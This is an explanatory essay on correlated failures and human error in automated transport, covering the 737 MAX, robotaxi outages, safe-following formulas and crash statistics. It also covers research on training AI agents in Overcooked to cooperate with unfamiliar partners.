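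Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same design flaw. Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. That is equal to about 19% of the 1,858 deaths counted on Western-built jets from 2011 to 2020, from one flaw in a model that airlines had flown for less than two years. But each crash also required a false reading from that aircraft's own sensor, so the fleet did not fail all at once, and regulators had time to ground it after the second crash.

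On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped almost simultaneously in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's figure of at least 100 cars. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in the city, and that the outage led to minor collisions and left passengers stranded on an expressway. Police said nobody was hurt. The number of collisions is hard to establish. Steven Shladover, a researcher at UC Berkeley, told Understanding AI that Chinese censors remove public posts about automated vehicles crashing.

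The cause is still uncertain. A column marking a hundred days since the stoppage, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes it to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had not published an explanation by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had resumed in some outer districts. If the column is right, the cars followed a rule that makes sense for one car that can't work out what to do on a quiet street, but is dangerous when a hundred cars follow it at once, some of them on fast roads. A draft national standard would require a car to use its own equipment to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help.

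The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, shows how a fault outside the cars can affect a whole fleet. The cut left nearly a third of the city without electricity and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was much smaller.

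Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m., and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the cars drove on by themselves, so at most about 60 stops ended with someone retrieving the car. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

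The queue also delayed the people trying to clear it. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and one caller waited 53 minutes. Some robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which they moved mattered. A post at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, argues that a company may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

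The human assistants were too slow during the power cut because hundreds of identical cars were sending them similar requests. This weakens the case for counting the power cut as evidence for the original claim, although old infrastructure did fail. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about which areas had lost power, so that they would make fewer requests, and by setting up an alert for sudden increases in requests.

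Shared software can spread a repair as well as a fault, whereas nobody can correct every tired driver at once. A company can also limit the damage by releasing an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now stages these releases and lets customers choose when to receive them, although delays leave computers unprotected against new attacks for longer.

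People's errors are not fully independent either, though they do not spread across a continent in an hour. Many drivers can skid on ice on the same morning, and pilots with similar training can make the same mistake, as nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study did when they followed false airspeed readings.

On ordinary days, people can still cause most of the harm in a largely automated system. Whether they do so over several decades depends on how often shared faults happen and what the machines do when they fail. Robotaxi failures so far have mostly left cars standing still, which is far less dangerous than if the same number had sped up, but the 737 MAX had no similarly safe way to fail.

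### Rescues that accident records leave out

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators found that the crew had logged neither this step nor the stall warning that had been shaking the controls. The next crew therefore took off without knowing what had gone wrong or what had worked. A count of fatal accidents includes the second crew's failure but not the first crew's recovery.

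PARC/CAST (2013), an American working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots, tried to estimate how common such rescues are, using reports from trained observers who had ridden in cockpits on normal flights. Malfunctions posed what the observers call a threat on 20% of these flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Nine flights in ten required some change to the plan the crew had entered into the flight computer, such as a new route from air traffic control.

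The working group also found that malfunctions played a part in more than half of the major incidents it reviewed, but only 15% of the accidents. It treats those incidents as cases in which pilots contained the risk. That reading is plausible, although investigators may be more likely to examine an incident closely when equipment has failed.

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by the pilots' union ALPA, uses the 20% to estimate that pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. From 2007 to 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights per accident. If crews dealt with a malfunction on a fifth of those flights, they did so about 126,000 times per accident. Dividing by 80%, a common estimate of the share of accidents that involve human error, gives 157,000.

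This does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they helped to cause, because a "threat" is anything that complicates a flight and might reduce its safety margin. It could be as minor as a faulty gauge with a working spare. Later accounts have made the finding sound stronger. The NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) describes the 20% as malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention".

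The figure is more useful as a threshold. If even one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident, pilots prevent at least as many accidents as human error contributes to. They very probably prevent more. By the same threshold, a pilotless airliner that eliminated every accident involving human error would still have more accidents than today's aircraft if it mishandled more than one in 157,000 of the malfunctions that pilots now deal with safely.

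Holbrook and colleagues compare accident data to the bullet holes in Allied bombers that returned from Second World War missions. The statistician Abraham Wald advised adding armour where the returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Aviation accident data has the opposite gap, because investigators study the few flights that end badly but almost none of the millions of safe ones.

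The gap can affect decisions about automation. Holbrook and colleagues cite Uber, which named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths in its plans for air taxis and concluded that companies would want to reach full autonomy "as quickly as possible". That conclusion follows only if the machine can also do what pilots do on flights where nothing goes wrong.

This work is hard to record because, as pilots and controllers told the NASA team, their colleagues regard adapting to routine problems as part of the job and see little reason to report it. A safe landing also doesn't prove good judgment, so not every good outcome should be counted as a human success. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable approach, but in PARC/CAST's data they did so in only 3% of cases. They landed safely in the other 97%, though about a tenth of the unstable approaches ended in a landing outside normal limits,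 such as one that was slightly long.

Flight data are similarly ambiguous. Of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, only 12.4% fully kept to the height and path in the published procedure. Some crews were probably avoiding storms, while others may have flown imprecisely. A newer approach is to look for good decisions directly. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* describes a team from NASA and Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, that analysed video of pilots in simulators to identify what they did well.

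Machines also make rescues that nobody counts. When a US Airways jet lost both engines to a flock of birds in 2009, the captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Investigators concluded that his decision gave those on board the best chance, and that the aircraft's protection against raising the nose too far had also helped. When a driverless car avoids a crash by braking for someone running a red light, there is usually no crash report. A fair comparison would have to include rescues by both people and machines.

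Human error can therefore remain the most common factor in accidents even when removing the humans would cause more accidents, as in the earlier calculation where the person was a backup. The objection applies most strongly to pilots and others who work inside the system. A speeding driver behind a robotaxi is seldom its backup, so replacing that driver eliminates fewer rescues, but it still eliminates some. Four drivers had steered around the Waymo stopped on US 101 before two other vehicles collided, and without the collision nobody would have had reason to mention them. Accident data also cannot measure some reasons to keep people in a system, such as their ability to refuse an order from whoever controls the machines.

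### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology and the company behind it. Operators left with the tasks that Bainbridge described are vulnerable to such blame because they have formal responsibility while the machine makes most of the decisions.

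The Uber crash in Tempe is a clear example. On the night of March 18, 2018, the test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the car's software first had trouble identifying her, then did not predict that she would cross in front of the car, and then did not carry out the right manoeuvre to avoid her.

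Uber's choices had made these errors more dangerous. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber had also programmed the software to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid stopping for false alarms. It had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one, so the safety driver was alone, and she was looking at her phone.

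Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, received three years of supervised probation, and was the only person convicted.

The driver in Uber's Tempe crash was partly to blame. Watching the road was her job, and she might well have prevented the death by doing it. A person in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault, but bears much more of the blame than their control over the outcome would justify. In Tempe, the software and the driver both had to fail for the crash to happen. Blaming only the driver overlooks the improvements Uber could have made beforehand to its braking software, staffing and supervision of drivers.

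Removing the driver from a car changes who can be blamed. After the stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco, there was no driver to blame, and officials questioned the companies directly. When another vehicle hits a robotaxi, however, the nearest person to blame is that vehicle's driver, and the robotaxi company usually writes the report. Regulators can still examine what the robotaxi did before the collision, as they did with Zoox's sudden braking.

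Misplaced blame weakens any argument based on how often each party was at fault, but it hardly affects crash rates, which are still about three times as high for human drivers as for Waymos.

### What "human error causes 90% of crashes" means

A national survey of American crashes found that driver error was the final failure in the chain of events leading to more than nine out of ten crashes, according to IIHS. Advocates of driverless cars often cite this figure, usually as 94%, as the share of crashes caused by human error, but the final failure is not the only cause. If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction with worn markings, the survey can record the late braking as the final failure, even though better lighting might have prevented the crash.

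The figure also says little about how dangerous people are compared with machines, because people drove practically all the cars in the survey.

Driverless cars would not necessarily prevent 90% of crashes either. In 2020, IIHS researchers used files on more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey to estimate how many would remain if every vehicle drove itself but took the same risks as people. Every crash involved a call for an ambulance and at least one towed vehicle. The researchers sorted the drivers' mistakes into five types.

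| Type of mistake | Examples |
|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another person will do |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, aggressive driving, following too closely |
| Execution and performance | Overcorrecting, a poor attempt to avoid a collision |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep |

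The researchers assumed that driverless cars would prevent crashes due only to sensing and perceiving mistakes (23% of the total) and those involving an incapacitated driver (another 10%), or about a third of all crashes. They considered a few of the rest unavoidable, such as those following a burst tyre, but most involved mistakes that a machine could also make. Mistakes in planning and deciding contributed to about 40% of all the crashes. For example, a car that can see perfectly may still drive too fast for a wet road if its designers or passengers want it to.

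The estimate is generous in assuming that sensors always work and software never malfunctions, but pessimistic in giving no credit for safer decisions. It covers only the safety gained from better perception and constant attention, so it is not a forecast of what driverless cars will achieve.

Waymo's record suggests that safer decisions add a great deal to safety. By its own count, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. That is well above a third, even though the cars share the road with people who still make all five types of mistake. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes and different roads, so the gap between them doesn't precisely measure how much careful driving adds. But a company could lose part of that benefit, even with the same sensors, if it made its cars drive less carefully to shorten journeys.

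Replacing human drivers can thus prevent most of today's crashes, but the benefit depends on how designers program the cars to drive. Alexandra Mueller, who led the IIHS study, said that designers would have to put safety ahead of what riders prefer. Waymo can enforce that priority because it owns and runs its cars. If people could buy driverless cars and set them to drive faster or follow more closely, some of the decisions behind that 40% of crashes would return.

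## Designing vehicles for people who break the rules

A car on a busy motorway can have other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, so it may have nowhere to go if one of them swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to show that no car can rule out every crash by its own behaviour, and that avoiding such traffic altogether would mean staying in the parking lot.

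Designers have to decide how much misbehaviour to plan for. If they assume everyone will obey the rules, the car will eventually hit someone who doesn't, but if they guard against everything people could physically do, it will hardly move. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) calls avoiding every situation that others could turn into a crash "neither meaningful nor possible". Practical designs lie in between, and they differ mainly in what the car must do after someone else makes a mistake.

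### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a method that turns the legal duty of care into formulas. A driver has to prepare for what other people might reasonably do, but not for the worst they could do.

The simplest formula gives the distance a car should keep from the one ahead. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard, and that the rear car speeds up for a moment before it reacts and then brakes less hard. The safe distance in meters is

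d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and brakes by at least b_min afterwards. The hardest braking it expects from the front car is b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

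The paper leaves the values to regulators, so the ones here are invented. Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (45 mph), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b_min at 6 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s². The rear car speeds up to 21 meters per second and covers 10.25 meters before braking, then needs another 36.75 meters to stop, for a total of 47 meters. The front car stops in 25 meters. The safe distance is therefore 22 meters, or 1.1 seconds of travel at the rear car's initial speed.

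| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 22 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 27 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 47 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 51 m |

A rear car following at 22 meters will hit the front car at about 17 mph if the front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the rule assumes, and the rear car brakes only as hard as the rule requires. Leaving enough room for the front car to stop instantly would prevent this, but a lane would then carry only about half as many cars.

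Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone follows the rules and the proof's assumptions hold, nobody crashes. They wanted a proof because counting miles driven is a slow way to establish safety. They estimate that showing a car causes no more than one fatal crash in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would restart after every software change. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 1% of that.

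*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that expecting all drivers to follow the rules is unrealistic, but uses RSS to determine who was responsible for a crash. Once two cars are dangerously close, RSS prescribes a response for each, and a driver who does not respond that way is responsible for any crash that follows. A driver who cuts in so closely that the car behind cannot avoid hitting him is responsible for the collision.

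If another driver fails to respond properly, RSS requires the car to brake or swerve to avoid a crash, provided it can do so without breaking the rules towards anyone else. The car plans this manoeuvre assuming that the other driver will carry on as he is. If no such manoeuvre exists, the crash happens and the car is blameless under RSS. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will never cause a crash, as RSS defines causing one.

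That definition can be lenient. Under the basic rules, the front car may brake at any rate up to b_max, even without a reason, so a robotaxi that brakes hard unnecessarily could be blameless if it is hit from behind. NHTSA, however, treated such braking as a defect in Zoox's vehicles. Engineers still use RSS to analyse safety, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), but a car can satisfy RSS and still be a hazard.

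### Comparison with an attentive driver

Another approach is to ask whether a good driver would have avoided the crash, whoever caused it. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo does this. The company tests its software in emergencies caused by another road user, such as a driver running a red light at speed. Most of the tests are simulated, and some are run on a track to check the simulations. The software has to do at least as well as NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), Waymo's model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger.

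No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The model also has the advantage of not having to choose one maneuver, as a real driver must. Waymo runs it three times, once only braking, once braking and swerving left, and once braking and swerving right, and counts the best result.

Waymo compares its software with the model within groups of similar situations, so that good results with cars can't hide bad ones with cyclists. The software does not have to beat the model in every variation of every emergency. The test cannot produce a crash rate, because it does not weight situations by how often they occur. It also leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately. Waymo (2022) reported that its software was consistently comparable to the model or better. Waymo designed the test, built the model and scored the results itself, so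 an outside check would be stronger evidence.

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated fatal crashes in Chandler with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, but only 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In the 39 simulations of the responding role, it also made about 4 crashes less severe and changed nothing in about 3. In all of the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, as often happens to Waymos on real roads.

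In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, the same group (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with the model of an attentive driver in 16 of these conflicts, all started by someone else and excluding cars hit from behind. The software prevented 12 crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 10 crashes and 84% for the model.

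A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, though the software also resulted in a lower injury risk than the model in all 16. The comparison covers only the emergency, because the model starts from wherever Waymo's driving had put the car.

Judging by the model's own score, a driver who did nothing to cause these real fatal crashes could have prevented most of them by paying attention. Designers who aim only to keep their cars free of blame could therefore fail to prevent much of this harm.

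### Avoiding one crash and causing another

A car that brakes hard for someone cutting in may avoid him but be hit by the driver behind. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing standards pay too little attention to such chains of events. They name ISO 21448 and ISO 34502, two international standards on the safety of automated driving functions, and UL 4600, which covers the overall case that a vehicle is safe. They think these standards focus on whether the vehicle's own systems work and give too little weight to the dangers it creates for surrounding traffic. For example, a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot makes him more likely to cut in, even if all its sensors are working.

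They propose two tests that an outside examiner could run without seeing the software. The first resembles a driving test, with set exercises such as following a car or responding when another car cuts in, some of them deliberately dangerous. The second puts the car in simulated everyday traffic to estimate how often it would crash. Because crashes are rare, the simulator makes dangerous behaviour more common and then corrects for this. For example, if it makes reckless cut-ins a hundred times as frequent, it can count each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash.

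The estimate depends on how accurately the simulation models people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already objected that a simulator may be accurate for one version of a car's software and wrong for the next, because a new quirk can confuse human drivers in ways that nobody has modelled. Developers can reduce the problem over short periods. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated what its car would have done if a test driver had not taken over. If the simulated car slowed more than the real one, Waymo used a model of human reactions to estimate when the driver behind would brake or swerve. But such a model covers only the next few seconds, and people who meet the same cautious cars every day may change their habits over months.

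### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to predict how habits might change. It models a crosswalk without a traffic light, where a pedestrian and a driver are in effect playing chicken. Each would rather go first, but if neither gives way, the pedestrian gets hurt.

In the model described in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, pedestrians wait for human drivers, who might be drunk or distracted, but walk out in front of driverless cars because they know the cars will stop. The cars' reliability removes the pedestrians' only reason to yield. Millard-Ball sees some good in this, since it could make city centres better places to walk, but driverless cars would be slow there, which might put people off using them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 blog post about the article, Millard-Ball imagined Manhattan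 and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

The prediction depends on whether people can tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 10,000 times as bad as waiting. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 100 and driverless cars never do. If the two kinds of car look alike, pedestrians should keep waiting until more than 99% of cars are driverless. If they are easy to tell apart, as they are when robotaxis are covered in sensors, pedestrians can step in front of the first driverless car.

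Even a perfectly cautious car traveling at 25 mph needs about 13 meters to stop, assuming a half-second response and braking of 8 m/s². People who have learned that these cars always stop may step out closer than that, so taking advantage of the cars' caution can cause injuries as well as delays.

There is little evidence that people exploit driverless cars on real roads. Aggressive drivers in a simulator took more liberties as automated cars became more common, and drivers in a field experiment accepted smaller gaps around an automated car. Only one of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed seems to have been deliberate. But nearly all of the behaviour that Millard-Ball predicted would be absent from crash reports, since a pedestrian who makes a robotaxi wait causes no crash. Waymo's passengers and managers noticed that yielding too readily caused problems. This gives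 some support to Millard-Ball's model, but it doesn't show that anyone took advantage of the cars on purpose.

### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to wait for others at stop signs and reliably let people in. By late 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive", Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, told the *Wall Street Journal*. He said the change was necessary for the service to grow in such a busy city, and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*).

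Passengers have benefited. One regular customer used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but she now thinks they get around at least as well as an Uber driver. Ludwick said that if a delivery truck is blocking a lane, for example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to pass it, as a person would. Obeying the rule against crossing the line would mean breaking the rule against obstructing traffic.

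Other behaviour reported in 2025 is harder to defend. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but could not issue a ticket because state law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. Bindley also reports a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling, and another that accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front end. In Austin, according to the car site MotorBiscuit, schools reported 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation. These incidents do not prove that assertive programming was the cause, since a car programmed to drive less assertively can also miss a sign or misread a school bus.

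Waymo's injury figures show no sign that its driving has become more dangerous. At the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles, its cars had had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers. The figure was the same after 271 million miles, so the 100 million miles in between must have been about as safe, compared with human driving, as those before. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Waymo's change in driving style, because the change began before 2026 and the company was expanding at the same time. Injury figures also leave out frightened pedestrians and illegal turns that hurt nobody.

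Assertiveness can solve only part of the problem in the crossing game, because a driverless car can't credibly threaten to run anyone over. It can make its intentions clear early by taking its turn promptly or edging forward. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says that assertive driving makes its cars more predictable. That may be true for other drivers, who expect a car to go when its turn comes, but someone still in the crosswalk could reasonably take the creeping as pressure. A basic principle of RSS is that right of way is "given, not taken", so a determined pedestrian can still make the car stop by stepping out.

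Assertive driving also makes fault harder to judge. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* points out that if a robotaxi pulls into a gap that many drivers would have left alone and someone hits it, an insurer has to decide whether the manoeuvre was acceptable or careless. This question rarely came up with earlier, more cautious robotaxis.

An automated car can be more cautious around some drivers than others. In the roundabout simulations by Lin and colleagues, automated cars left more margin around human drivers than around each other. They also treated drivers in the outer lane as 2.3 times as unpredictable as those in the inner lane, because outer-lane drivers have more freedom to move. Varying its caution this way lets a car keep moving among predictable drivers and still protect itself from unpredictable ones. Software could also learn how individual drivers behave, but it would then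 have to handle people unlike those it had learned from.

### What the rules require

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). An automated driving system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). The draft approved in January described this driver as "competent and careful" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

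A car that relied on everyone else obeying the law would not meet this requirement, because careful drivers expect some misbehaviour, such as children running into the road and drivers changing lanes without looking. Taken literally, the requirement also rules out needless hard braking, which a careful person would avoid but RSS can excuse. The car does not have to prevent every crash that other people cause. If it were hit from behind while waiting at a red light, it would still meet the standard, since a careful driver could hardly have done better.

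The wording still has to be turned into something an examiner can check. Kusano and colleagues describe two methods from the draft of ISO 34502. A developer can limit how often the car may behave dangerously, or require it to prevent any crash that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent. A limit on frequency allows rare blunders that a person would never make. Comparing the car with the model driver in every situation would catch those blunders, but no developer can test every situation. Waymo therefore combines the two methods.

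The draft UN rules rely on a safety case rather than a single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, record data on board and keep monitoring their vehicles after they go on sale. Much will therefore depend on whether regulators challenge a developer's assumptions about other people, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

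The rules do not automatically take effect in the United States. NHTSA helped draft them and asked for public comments in January 2026. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so only has to give written notice of the reason.

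## Training AI agents to work with unlike or uncooperative partners

Engineers can program a car to keep a safe following distance, but many AI agents learn how to deal with others through practice. An agent that has practised only with cooperative partners that think as it does may do badly with a person who thinks differently and doesn't cooperate. Most of the evidence comes from games and small groups of language models, where researchers can swap one partner and keep everything else the same.

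### Private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as partners or opponents. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works less well when the other player is a teammate. In a contest, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent does no worse if the opponent makes a mistake. In the paper's example, the agent picks a move that should earn 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent errs. In a joint task, an agent that expects a perfect partner picks a move that should earn 8 points and gets 1 when the partner errs.

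Copies can also settle on private conventions. Agents trained together to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would understand straight away.

Carroll and colleagues tested how well AI agents work with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained a simple model to imitate them. They then trained one agent with copies of itself, one in a population of three agents, and one with the imitation model as its partner. Sixty people each played with one of these agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the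 better of them in the remaining two.

The self-play agent's habits help explain its results. In one kitchen it used only the top pot, so it waited there for soup while its human partner filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen it usually acted as if traffic would go in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

Some players did not try to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see where it would fail. Carroll and colleagues removed up to 41 of about 300 games for such reasons before their main analysis. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance. The result therefore applies mainly to people who want to cooperate.

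Private conventions may also cause less of the problem than they seem to. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values, then paired each with a copy of itself and with each of the other nine. It also trained ten more agents that still practised only with themselves but started each game from a position that had come up when different agents played together.

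| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, twin | Wider practice, own copy | Wider practice, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the three kitchens where twins did badly together, wider practice closed between 40% and 87% of the gap. Much of the failure therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible plans. A person who leaves plates on several counters can stop a trained agent from making progress, even though it can perform every step of the recipe.

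### Practising with varied partners

Training with varied partners is an obvious remedy if narrow practice is the problem. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents by self-play and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent with all 96 as partners, a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. The 32 agents had different conventions, and including their earlier versions added a range of skill levels.

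In games with 114 people, teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play or with an imitation human. People also preferred the new agent as a partner. The unskilled practice partners were essential. When paired with an imitation human, the agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the researchers left the earlier versions out of its training. When paired with an untrained partner, the team delivered 8.6 soups with the earlier versions in training and 1.0 without them. Increasing the training pool from 4 agents to 32 raised the score from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised the score only to 10.8.

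An agent trained to maximize its average score can neglect its most difficult partners, because it scores more points with easy ones. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) therefore gave an agent more practice with the partners it did worst with. This shifts the goal from the best average score towards the best possible score with the worst partner, which is closer to what a safety engineer wants.

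Partners can also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play spoiled this person's plan because its practice partners, though varied in skill and convention, had all learned to make onion soup, which takes fewer steps.

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might do better if one agent practised in many kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that it does, including with human partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues then varied both partners and kitchens. They also trained their agent to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner. Seventy-three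 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. They scored highest with this agent, although it had never practised in those kitchens and four of the others had.

In the newest results, language models write the agent. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model two hours to write a program that plays the game, test it against a copy of itself and revise it. They told the models that the program had to work with partners written independently. They used six harder kitchens that Gessler and colleagues had designed, some of which require the cooks to work out a convention as they play. The table gives average scores over the six kitchens, and negative scores mean a pair lost more points than it earned.

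| How the agent was made | With its own copy | With an independently made twin |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Self-play with wider practice | 164 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Training with a wider range of partners had nearly closed the gap in one of the old kitchens but achieved little here, so private conventions matter when a task depends on them. Fictitious Co-Play also seems to have a drawback, since its agents scored only a third as much with their own copies as self-play agents did. They may have trained badly in the harder kitchens, but they may also have learned not to rely on partners because some of those they trained with were incompetent. This drawback is avoidable, because the programs did better than self-play in both columns.

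More capable models work better with unfamiliar partners only if the developer asks them to. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with their own copies, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and their scores with twins.

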